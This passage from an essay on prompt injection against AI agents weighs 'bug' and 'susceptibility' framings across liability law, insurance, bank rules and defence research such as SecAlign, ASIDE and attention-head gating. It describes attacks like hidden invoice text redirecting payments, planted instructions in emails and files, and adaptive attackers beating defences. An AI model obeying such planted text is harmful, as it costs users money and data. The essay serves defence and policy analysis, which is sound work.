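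Reading every request carefully may not be enough either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. A user might let an agent copy a customer list into a folder, and an hour later let it share the folder with a contractor, which gives the contractor the list even though neither request looks wrong.

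*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how 303 people responded to deception through AI agents, nonetheless argues for doing more to help users, whom it calls "the last line of defense". The trial by Lain and colleagues gives this some support, since warnings above fake emails helped employees. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Many of those rejections are presumably about the quality of the plan, but they show that people do read a request when it contains something to judge.

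Asking the user to confirm an action works best when it is rare and shows the consequence, such as the amount of a payment and who will receive it. Designs like CaMeL can help because they ask only when an action fails a policy check. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks. Their agent can ask the user once whether to trust the email, instead of asking about each task. But if the email is malicious, a user who carelessly agrees to trust it approves all ten tasks.

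### What developers and governments have done

Developers released the first browser agents in stages. Anthropic began in August 2025 with a pilot of its Chrome extension for 1,000 subscribers, and blocked the agent from some kinds of sites, including financial services. When OpenAI released Atlas that October, its agent couldn't download files or run code in the browser. It paused on sensitive sites such as banks unless the user was watching, and users could run it without access to their logged-in accounts. These limits follow the susceptibility framing, since they restrict what a hijacked agent can do. OpenAI's promise in December to "discover and patch" attacks follows the bug framing.

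Anthropic also released Claude Code's auto mode gradually. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature in March as a research preview for one type of subscription, and the company opened it to everyone in July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, while large organisations could still choose whether to turn it on.

Before changing the default, Anthropic went through something like a bug-fixing cycle with the safety company Apollo Research. Apollo found attacks that got past the software, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks that the software missed fell from 12% to 7%. A strict rule that known bugs must be fixed before release would have delayed the change. Anthropic went ahead because its tests suggested that having a person click through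 requests was worse.

This comparison with the alternative is a sensible addition to the susceptibility framing, because neither option was free of risk. But it can justify too much, since being safer than an inattentive user is a low standard and doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable for every task. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

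Governments have been more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance from five countries that CISA announced in May, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It recommends giving agents little access and autonomy at first, expanding both as evaluations justify it, and reducing them after failures. It also recommends that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.

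In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only on the first day. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm. The records look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.

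This is mostly the susceptibility framing, but the agencies also describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" and recommend managing them within existing security practice, including by patching problems found through monitoring. Unlike OpenAI, they warn that controls designed for people don't always work for agents. Their limit on tasks is also much stricter than current practice. An assistant that reads a person's email and can send replies is already doing sensitive work, and companies sell such assistants to the public.

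## How each framing changes who pays for the harm

However tightly a company limits its agents, a few attacks will succeed, and somebody has to bear the loss. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the London think tank RUSI, gives a simple example. A very small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A criminal emails the business an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money there. The owner hasn't clicked a malicious link or approved the payment.

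Suppose an AI agent pays a fake £900 invoice that seems to come from a regular supplier. The criminal ought to repay the money but has probably disappeared with it. The agent can't repay it, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that existing US law doesn't hold software responsible. The loss could therefore fall on the business, its bank, the company that sold the agent, the developer of the model inside it, or perhaps an insurer. If the business also owes the real supplier £900, it will normally still have to pay, because paying a criminal doesn't settle the debt.

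Treating an AI system's gullibility as a software bug leads to product law, which makes manufacturers pay for the harm that defects cause. Treating it as a human-like susceptibility leads to the rules on employees who make mistakes and customers who fall for scams.

### Product liability

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Both the developer and any company that sells the software under its own name count as manufacturers. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

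A claim over the forged invoice fails this test without any need to examine the agent, because the directive compensates only natural persons, and only for injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Stolen money is a pure economic loss, which the directive excludes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a private customer whose agent loses money isn't compensated either.

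Suppose the hidden text makes a private person's agent delete family photographs that have no backup. Under the directive, a court would then have to decide whether the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court would consider the agent's design, its foreseeable use and any cybersecurity rules that apply to it, but wouldn't have to find a faulty line of code or establish that a repair exists. A legal defect can therefore lack two of the four marks of a patchable bug, a known cause and a complete fix, so a lasting susceptibility can qualify.

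Under the directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so it wouldn't be enough for the seller to say that everyone knows agents can be misled and that its website has a warning about it. However, the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective, so the improvement from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 wouldn't prove that Opus 4.8 was defective.

No court has yet decided how much resistance to planted text the public is entitled to expect. A claimant's easiest argument would probably be that no assistant should be able to delete files permanently because of a stranger's email. That argument is about permissions, so no one would have to agree on an acceptable attack success rate.

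Manufacturers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. Under the directive, a manufacturer loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive expressly creates no duty to supply updates, but a company that could have retrained its agent against a new attack, and didn't, can't excuse itself by saying that the attack appeared after the sale. The defence also fails if no update could have stopped the attack, because the weakness already existed at the time of sale.

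The state-of-the-art defence excuses a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. It doesn't matter whether anyone could have repaired it. Prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022, so a manufacturer can hardly argue that nobody could have discovered it.

The seller could still argue that nobody could have discovered this particular trick, and this argument helps developers more under the bug framing than under the susceptibility framing. If the defect is a specific flaw, such as the rule that let data out in EchoLeak, the date of its discovery might excuse the seller. But if the defect is a general tendency to obey strangers, every new trick is just another example of something already known.

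Other provisions also help the owner of the photographs. The seller can't reduce its liability by blaming the criminal or by putting an exclusion in the contract. If the technology is too complex for the owner to prove a defect in the usual way, it may be enough to show that a defect is likely, although the seller can try to rebut this. The owner can sue the seller of the agent, and also the developer of the model inside it if the model was defective. But the owner's carelessness can reduce the award, for instance if they ignored an update that would have prevented the loss.

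Since the directive doesn't cover stolen money, the small business needs another claim. It probably has a contract with the company that sold the agent, but such contracts often cap compensation. It could also sue for negligence, although English courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility for it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, that would have made negligence easier to prove in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules again in October 2026, while centre-right members argued that the existing AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei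 discusses the gaps the withdrawal left.

### A ban on known vulnerabilities

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for products but does not deal with compensation for victims. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that criminals are actively exploiting, and the Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The Act covers software that people install and the remote services that software needs, but generally not services that people use only through a website. An agent built into a browser is therefore more likely to be covered than one on a web page.

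Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces the Act's rule that manufacturers must sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, so the rule still covers prompt injection if it is called a susceptibility, and prompt injection is certainly known. Read literally, the rule seems to ban every agent that reads strangers' text, since none can resist every attack.

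That reading is probably too strict. The requirement applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment, and the Act generally requires a level of security appropriate to those risks. A vulnerability also counts as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. The opposite reading, that "known" covers only specific flaws with a catalogue number, is too lenient, because it would let a manufacturer sell an agent that obeys any stranger as long as nobody had catalogued the exact wording of an attack.

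A reading between these two, which applies the rule to the whole product, including the limits around the model, fits the Act better. An agent that can be misled has a known weakness that criminals can use if it takes new bank details from any invoice, but they can't easily use that weakness to steal £900 if the agent can pay only suppliers already on file. The Act also supports this reading by requiring manufacturers to limit the routes of attack and reduce the impact of incidents. No court has ruled on the question, and a manufacturer that guesses wrong risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

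The Act wouldn't get the business its money back, but it might help the owner of the photographs. Under the liability directive, a product is presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

### When the law treats the agent like staff

Employers usually bear the loss when an honest employee pays the wrong person. In 2015, a credit controller at Peebles Media Group, a Scottish publisher, received emails that seemed to come from her managing director and sent £193,250 to criminals. The company's bank refunded £85,000, and the company sued her for about £108,000. In 2019, a judge in Edinburgh rejected the claim. By the same logic, a business that uses an AI agent to pay invoices would bear the loss when the agent pays a criminal. Unlike the publisher, though, the business can try to recover the money from the agent's supplier.

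The rules on employees are more useful when somebody else suffers the loss. Suppose a bookkeeping firm's agent reads the forged invoice and pays it from a client's account. The client could argue vicarious liability or negligent supervision. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that staff commit at work, even if the employer wasn't careless. But the employee must have committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to break. Negligent supervision avoids this problem because the fault is the employer's own, such as giving an unsuitable person too much power or failing to check their work.

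The client would argue that the firm knew strangers could mislead its agent but still let it pay into new accounts without a second check. Under the susceptibility framing, the firm can't reply that it was waiting for a patch. The five governments' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks isn't law, but the client's lawyers could cite it as evidence of what a careful firm does.

The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could fly at full price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot,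 told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

In Moffatt v Air Canada, Rivers treated the chatbot as software and still made the airline pay. He held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. His reasoning didn't make the chatbot an employee, though people often cite the case as if it did. In *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as a small step from earlier law, which held companies responsible for pre-programmed tools.

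The decision gives the bookkeeping firm's client only a little support. It doesn't bind any court, and Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. It also involved no criminal, so Air Canada couldn't argue that it was a victim too, as the bookkeeping firm could.

California has ruled out one argument like Air Canada's by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But *Civil Code section 1714.46* still lets them present evidence about causation and foreseeability. In the invoice case, the seller of the agent couldn't argue that the agent made its own decision, but it could argue that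 a criminal caused the loss. The claimant would answer that the seller could foresee such a crime, and might quote the seller's statements that injection will never be fully solved.

Legal scholars disagree about how far the comparison with staff should go. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should judge AI by objective standards of conduct, because software has no intentions to examine. In their view, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a person with an AI agent. A court would therefore compare the bookkeeping firm's agent with a careful clerk.

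In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt is more doubtful about borrowing from the law of human agents. Employers control staff through incentives, supervision and penalties, which Kolt argues may not work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. The threat of dismissal might make a clerk check an invoice twice, but it does nothing to a model. The comparison with a clerk can therefore set the standard an agent must meet, but the firm needs other ways to ensure the agent meets it.

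### Whether anyone can deceive a machine

Some of these rules depend on whether the agent was deceived, a question English courts have faced since long before AI. In *R v Hands* (1887), thieves put brass discs the size of a penny into a cigarette machine. The court treated this as theft because the machine's owner had agreed to part with cigarettes only for real coins. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether the machine had been deceived.

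Offences of deception were harder to apply when someone cheated a machine. In 1903 a judge defined deceiving as inducing "a man to believe" something false, and later courts followed him. In *Davies v Flackett*, reported in 1973, a driver had left an automatic car park without paying, and the judges doubted that a machine could be deceived. In 2004 the High Court noted in *Re Holmes* that the prevailing opinion was still that a machine couldn't be deceived.

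Parliament had already tried one solution for forgery, a 1981 Act that counts getting a machine to respond to a false document as getting a person to accept it. Prosecutors used the Act against Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold, who had broken into British Telecom's Prestel service with other people's passwords. The House of Lords ruled in the two men's favour in 1988 because the electronic signals they had sent weren't a false document of the kind the Act covered.

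Under the Fraud Act 2006, fraud by false representation depends on what the criminal did and intended, so the prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone believed the lie. Section 2(5) says that a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". The criminal who sends the forged invoice therefore seems to be guilty even if no human reads it.

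The hidden text may not count as a false statement, because an instruction such as "use these bank details" is neither true nor false. But section 2(5) also covers anything that implies a false statement, and an invoice with bank details implies that the account belongs to the supplier. A command to send money, with no invoice and no pretence about who is asking, would fit section 2(5) less well. A prosecutor might then use the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers unauthorised access to computers.

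The Fraud Act determines whether the criminal committed an offence, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss. Insurance policies and refund rules each have their own wording, and much of it is still written for cases where the criminal misled a person.

### What insurers cover

Business crime policies often cover computer fraud and social engineering fraud separately. Computer fraud roughly means that a criminal breaks into a system and moves the money, while social engineering fraud means that an employee believes a lie and sends it. The maximum payout for social engineering fraud is often much lower.

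The difference cost Mississippi Silicon Holdings, an American manufacturer, most of its claim. Criminals posing as a supplier sent it new bank details by email, and its staff paid them more than $1 million. Its insurance policy covered up to $1 million for fraudulent computer transfers, but only if they were made without the company's knowledge or consent. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the employees had known about the payments and approved them, so the company could claim only the $100,000 its policy allowed for social engineering.

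Courts have reached different results under other insurance policies. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that the energy company Apache's computer fraud insurance did not cover its loss after staff accepted false bank details for a supplier, partly because the criminals' email was only incidental to the deception. In 2018 another court allowed a claim by Medidata, a software company that had lost about $4.8 million, because the criminals had manipulated its email system so that their messages seemed to come from its president.

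An AI agent makes the line harder to draw. The small business could argue that nobody there knew about the £900 payment, and that planted text had made its software misbehave, much as in Medidata's case. Its insurer could answer that the owner had consented in advance by letting the agent pay invoices. If the insurer won, the business might try its social engineering cover, but that could require the criminal to have misled an employee. Unless the policy mentions AI agents, neither kind of cover might pay for the loss.

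Some insurers have begun to cover AI risks explicitly, while others exclude them. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that covers payments made on fraudulent instructions that use deepfakes or other AI. In 2025 W. R. Berkley wrote a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, which could leave the seller of the agent uninsured if the small business sued it. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, wrote optional generative AI exclusions for use from January 2026. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers insurance for AI agents that pass its security tests.

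Insurance suits the susceptibility framing because an insurer can cover a weakness that hasn't been fixed if it knows how often losses happen, how large they are, and whether they happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 businesses, each of which receives one forged invoice a year, and their AI agents pay 0.5% of these invoices. The insurer can expect about 500 claims. If the losses are independent, the number will rarely be below 450 or above 550, and the insurer can set a price. But if all the businesses use the same agent, and a criminal sends them a forged invoice that it pays half the time, the insurer could face 50,000 claims in a week. An insurer may reasonably refuse to cover that risk at any price a small business would pay.

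### Refunds for people who fall for scams

Britain has tried making firms pay for losses caused by a lasting human weakness. For years, customers tricked into sending money from their accounts depended largely on their bank's goodwill for a refund, or later on a voluntary code that some banks had signed. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023) that a bank has no general duty to refuse a payment its customer has personally authorised, even if the customer is being deceived.

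Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades a customer to send them money. The rules cover consumers, charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank can withhold up to £100, and the bank that received the money pays half of the refund. A victim who was grossly negligent can lose the refund, unless they were vulnerable. If the £900 invoice had fooled the small business's owner personally, they would probably get at least £800 back, with each bank paying about £400.

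The refunds have worked for victims. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that in the first nine months firms returned 88% of the money lost in cases the rules covered, about £112 million. It is much less clear whether the rules have reduced fraud. According to the industry body UK Finance, the number of cases fell by 20% in 2024, but the rules weren't in force for most of that year. In the first half of 2025, cases fell by a further 8% compared with a year earlier, while losses rose by 12% to £257.5 million. These totals don't show what would have happened without the rules.

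The scheme is still a useful example of how to divide responsibility. Banks didn't cause their customers' gullibility and can't remove it. They have to pay because they can delay payments, check the name on an account and close criminals' accounts, and because the cost gives them a reason to do so. The receiving bank's half matters because only that bank can examine the criminal's account.

When an agent makes the payment, the small business may not benefit from the scheme. RUSI explains that the rules cover a criminal who manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and they don't specify what happens when the target is software. The business could instead claim a refund on the grounds that the payment was unauthorised. But customers can consent to payments in advance, and the bank would argue that the owner did so by setting up the agent. The business might therefore not get a refund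 under either set of rules.

The answer may depend on what the owner agreed to. Permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details doesn't obviously include permission to pay a new account, though permission to settle any invoice under £1,000 might. A regulator could close most of this gap with a rule that a criminal who misleads a customer's agent counts as having misled the customer, much as the 1981 forgery law did for machines.

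American banks have moved in the other direction. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, announced on 13 October 2026 that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). Bank of America is limiting agents' access until it has worked out who is liable for payments the agents authorise, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

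In November, Citi changed its online user agreement to warn customers against using outside agents with its services (PYMNTS, *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). According to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, Citi now treats everything such an agent does as the customer's own act, even if the agent has been hacked. 송 also reports that PNC and Citizens have made similar changes and that Wells Fargo's is due on 24 November. The message to customers, as Collins (2026) sums it up in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, is that they are on their own if an agent is hacked or makes a mistake.

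US federal law may override these terms. It limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. However, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it. Lawmakers wrote that exception with relatives and employees in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to a customer who gives a password to software. Business accounts come under different rules, which leave more to the contract.

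### Does the comparison with scams let developers off?

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams. It argues that people can be trained to resist scams, which exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, but only developers can change the language model design that prompt injection exploits. Treating the two as the same kind of problem shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

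Some evidence supports the objection. In the post that made the comparison, OpenAI also advised users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and give the agent narrow instructions. This advice is sensible, but a user who ignores it is easier to blame. The American banks' terms go further by making the customer bear the whole loss, although the customer can do less about a model's weakness than anyone else involved.

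The claim about training is much weaker. In the largest trials, phishing lessons barely changed how often employees clicked, so others largely have to manage people's susceptibility too. The British refund rules show that a country can accept a weakness as permanent without leaving the cost with whoever has it. The comparison with scams can support charging either the user or the firm, depending on which country's treatment of scams it draws on.

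There is also a good argument that knowing about a lasting risk increases a developer's duty. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand described carelessness as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a company sells its agent to 100,000 small businesses, each business receives one forged £900 invoice a year, and the agents pay 0.5% of them. The expected loss is £450,000 a year. A check on changed bank details would prevent 90% of that, or £405,000, and would cost £100,000 a year including the customers' time, so leaving it out would be careless. This holds whether or not anyone can fix the model itself. A developer that calls the risk permanent also makes it hard to deny that P is above zero.

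English law has an older rule about lasting tendencies. Under the Animals Act 1971, someone who keeps an animal with a known dangerous characteristic can be liable for the harm it does even if they weren't careless. The keeper can't remove the characteristic as a developer might patch software, and knowing about it makes the keeper's legal position worse. The rule applies to the keeper, not the breeder, and on a simple reading the keeper of an AI agent would be the business that uses it. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers, watches how it behaves and can retrain it overnight resembles a keeper more than a breeder does.

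So The Decoder is right that the comparison to people can be used to excuse developers, but the comparison doesn't justify excusing them. The small business faces more serious obstacles in the cap in its contract and the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss, and both would remain even if everyone called prompt injection a bug.

A duty based on knowledge can also discourage testing. A developer that measures and publishes its attack success rates gives claimants evidence that it knew about the risk, while one that doesn't test can plead ignorance. The state-of-the-art defence in the European Union's product directive avoids this problem because it depends on the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so a developer can't use its own lack of testing as an excuse.

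## How each framing changes research priorities

The argument over who should cover the losses from prompt injection would matter much less if researchers found a fix. People who regard the flaw as a bug will want researchers to build a model that keeps instructions separate from data. Those who see it as gullibility may expect it to fade as models get smarter, or they may assume it will last and prefer research on limiting, detecting and undoing the damage.

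### Building the boundary into the network

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the goal as a model that can read untrusted text for information without letting the text change its goals or permissions. Early attempts relied on training. StruQ (2024) puts special markers around data and trains the model to ignore any instructions between them, while a filter stops outsiders from inserting their own markers. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), known handwritten attacks almost never beat StruQ, but computer-optimised attacks against it worked about 60% of the time.

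Its successor, SecAlign, trains a model to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to a planted one. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that when the training examples always put the planted instruction last, the model learned to ignore whatever came last, even if it was the user's real request. That model completed only 15.5% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. When the researchers moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning, it completed 84.5%. Adaptive attackers later beat this improved version 96% of the time.

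Newer methods change the network itself. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the word "send" normally gets the same numbers in a stranger's email as in the user's request. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) pairs up the numbers for each token of data, such as the email's text, and rotates each pair a quarter turn, from (x, y) to (−y, x). An attacker can't undo this by imitating the user's tone, because the software applies the rotation based on where the text came from. On one set of attacks, the average success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, although the training included no attacks.

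Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, work on attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much it draws on each earlier token. Their method works roughly like this:

1. The software around the model labels each token as trusted or untrusted. The user's request is trusted, and a web page or email is not. A third label covers the tags that mark out the conversation.
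2. Before the model produces its next token, each head gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the head draws more information from tokens with larger weights.
3. The method multiplies each weight by a "gate", a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the head and the labels. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

   new weight = (gate × old weight) ÷ (sum of gate × old weight over all tokens)

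4. Training adjusts only the gates, using the same kind of examples as SecAlign. A model with 70 billion adjustable numbers needs just 46,080 gates.

Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.5 to the user's request and 0.5 to a planted order to send money. Multiplying these weights by gates of 1 and 0.1 gives 0.5 and 0.05, which rescale to about 0.91 and 0.09. Other heads still attend to the untrusted text so that the model can summarise it.

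The researchers tested the gates with RL-Hammer, one of the automated attackers that He and colleagues used. These are the highest success rates that any version of the attacker achieved:

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

This is a large improvement, but the 10% may understate the risk. That figure came from an attacker that had practised against SecAlign. The one that practised against the gates succeeded only 3% of the time, probably because it succeeded too rarely during practice to learn much. The researchers also developed an attack specifically against the gates, using the model's internal numbers. It eventually worked in half of the test cases, but needed about three times as much computing as it did against the undefended model. Tripling the computing an attacker needs is useful,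 but no amount of computing lets an attacker turn a surname into a command in a parameterised query.

Shilov and colleagues also used Ye and colleagues' classifier for measuring role confusion. With the gates, the model identified tool output as tool output much more reliably, and planted text looked less like the user's. The method therefore seems to act on a measurable cause, which supports the bug framing, even though it doesn't entirely remove this class of fault.

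Separation can make an agent less useful. In one benchmark, Llama completed 33.7% of the tasks without the gates and 18.3% with them, although it did about as well with them in most other tests. Shilov and colleagues' adaptation of ASIDE almost stopped using tools. Some tasks also require an agent to follow a stranger's instructions, such as a guide to installing a program, and the gates can't determine which strangers to trust.

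*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls separating instructions from data a key research problem, "if attainable", but predicts that false data will mislead agents even if they never follow a planted instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that training for separation can make this worse. In their test, the user asked only for a summary of a work email, but the email claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly replied 54.0% of the time, and the version with SecAlign training did so 88.2% of the time. Anyone who relies on separation to cure prompt injection is therefore assuming that planted instructions cause most of the harm.

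### Whether more capable models are harder to mislead

OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or affordable. Nobody can test such a model yet, so researchers can only check whether today's more capable models are harder to mislead than less capable ones.

Within a single family, more capable models are often harder to attack. Schneier reproduced figures from Anthropic in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, 30.4% against Terra, and 20.0% against Sol, the most capable of the three. *I-HITL* (2026) tested ten models and found that the more advanced GPT and Gemini models were generally more resilient, while no attack worked on any Claude model. It still concludes that better models are "not a solid foundation for security", because new attacks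 keep appearing.

Across model families, capability is only weakly related to resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rates of the 13 models in their contest with the models' scores on a hard science test and found a correlation of −0.31. Capability would therefore account for only about a tenth of the variation, and with so few models the result could easily be chance. They found that a model's family and training mattered more. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, since attackers succeeded 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, one of the company's smaller models, far less often than against Sol.

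Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample in *INFUSE*. They planted instructions in files and other material that 19 models encountered during programming and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, but only 8.4% against GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model from the same family. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task and carried it out along with the task. Attacks succeeded less often against the newer GPT-5.4 (12.6%), but still more often than against GPT-5-Nano.

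An attack has to mislead the model, and the model then has to be competent enough to do what the attacker wants:

chance of success = chance of misleading the model × chance that the misled model carries out the action

Suppose an attacker misleads a weak model half the time, but the model manages the harmful task in only 20% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 10% of the time. If a stronger model is misled only 30% of the time but manages the task in 90% of those cases, the attack succeeds 27% of the time. The stronger model is misled less often but is more dangerous. This may explain why, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), models that produced better work were also more likely to take harmful actions. It probably explains only part of the gap in harmful actions between GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano, because the smaller model still completed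 63.3% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.

A model's resistance also depends on the kind of attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested planted text in documents that models use to write compliance paperwork. Open commands to override the model's instructions never worked on Claude Sonnet 5, but attempts to falsify the content worked 45% of the time. The model was much better at refusing planted commands than at doubting planted claims.

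The evidence gives OpenAI's expectation some support, but doesn't show that intelligence alone makes models more resistant. Developers may give their best models more security training, in which case the differences within the GPT-5.6 family might have little to do with intelligence. To separate the two effects, researchers could give models of several sizes the same security training and test them with the same attackers.

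### Containment, detection and recovery

Research on containment, such as CaMeL, doesn't depend on models becoming harder to mislead. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, propose another design, which lets untrusted material through only in restricted forms. An agent comparing hotels might receive a price as a number and the availability as a yes or no. A number can't contain an order to email the user's files to a stranger, though the price can still be wrong. Researchers still need to find out how many useful tasks an agent can do without receiving free-form text from untrusted sources.

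Detection has made less progress. On a set of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence and about 44% of the time with either of two detection models. Telling the agent not to follow planted instructions reduced the success rate to 14.3%. Recognising an attack doesn't always prevent it, either. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that some models warned the user about a planted instruction and followed it anyway.

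Making a model ignore planted text can also make it worse at reporting that text. When Shilov and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and flag attacks, it flagged 11% of the attacks without the gates and 3% with them. When they kept only the gates that increased attention to untrusted text, it flagged 28%, and it obeyed the attacks no more often than with all the gates. A company that relies on its agent to report attacks might therefore prefer different gates from a company that only wants its agent to keep working.

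Recovery has the least evidence of all. In October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives guidance on responding when advanced agents act without authority during training and testing. It covers evidence, shutdown and containment, but its definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed. A company whose agent has deleted files on a stranger's orders can therefore use only some of the advice.

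### What public bodies have asked for

In January 2026, NIST asked for advice on agent security, with questions that cover both framings. It asked how to make models more robust to prompt injection and how to patch agents, but also how to monitor agents, restrict their surroundings and reverse unwanted actions. It also asked which research deserves priority and whether fields outside AI and cybersecurity have useful lessons. The phishing trials could be one source of such lessons.

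The institute marked nine questions for people with little time to answer. These include the questions on restricting, monitoring and reversing what agents do, and a broad one on security controls that mentions robust models. They don't include the questions on patching and research priorities. This suggests that the institute most urgently wanted help with agents already in use, though it doesn't show that the institute had given up on fixing the models.

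*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that AI agents bring new threats and that existing security practices need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to provide guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common request was to extend existing security frameworks instead of creating a new one. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, asked for incentives for companies to build security in from the start.

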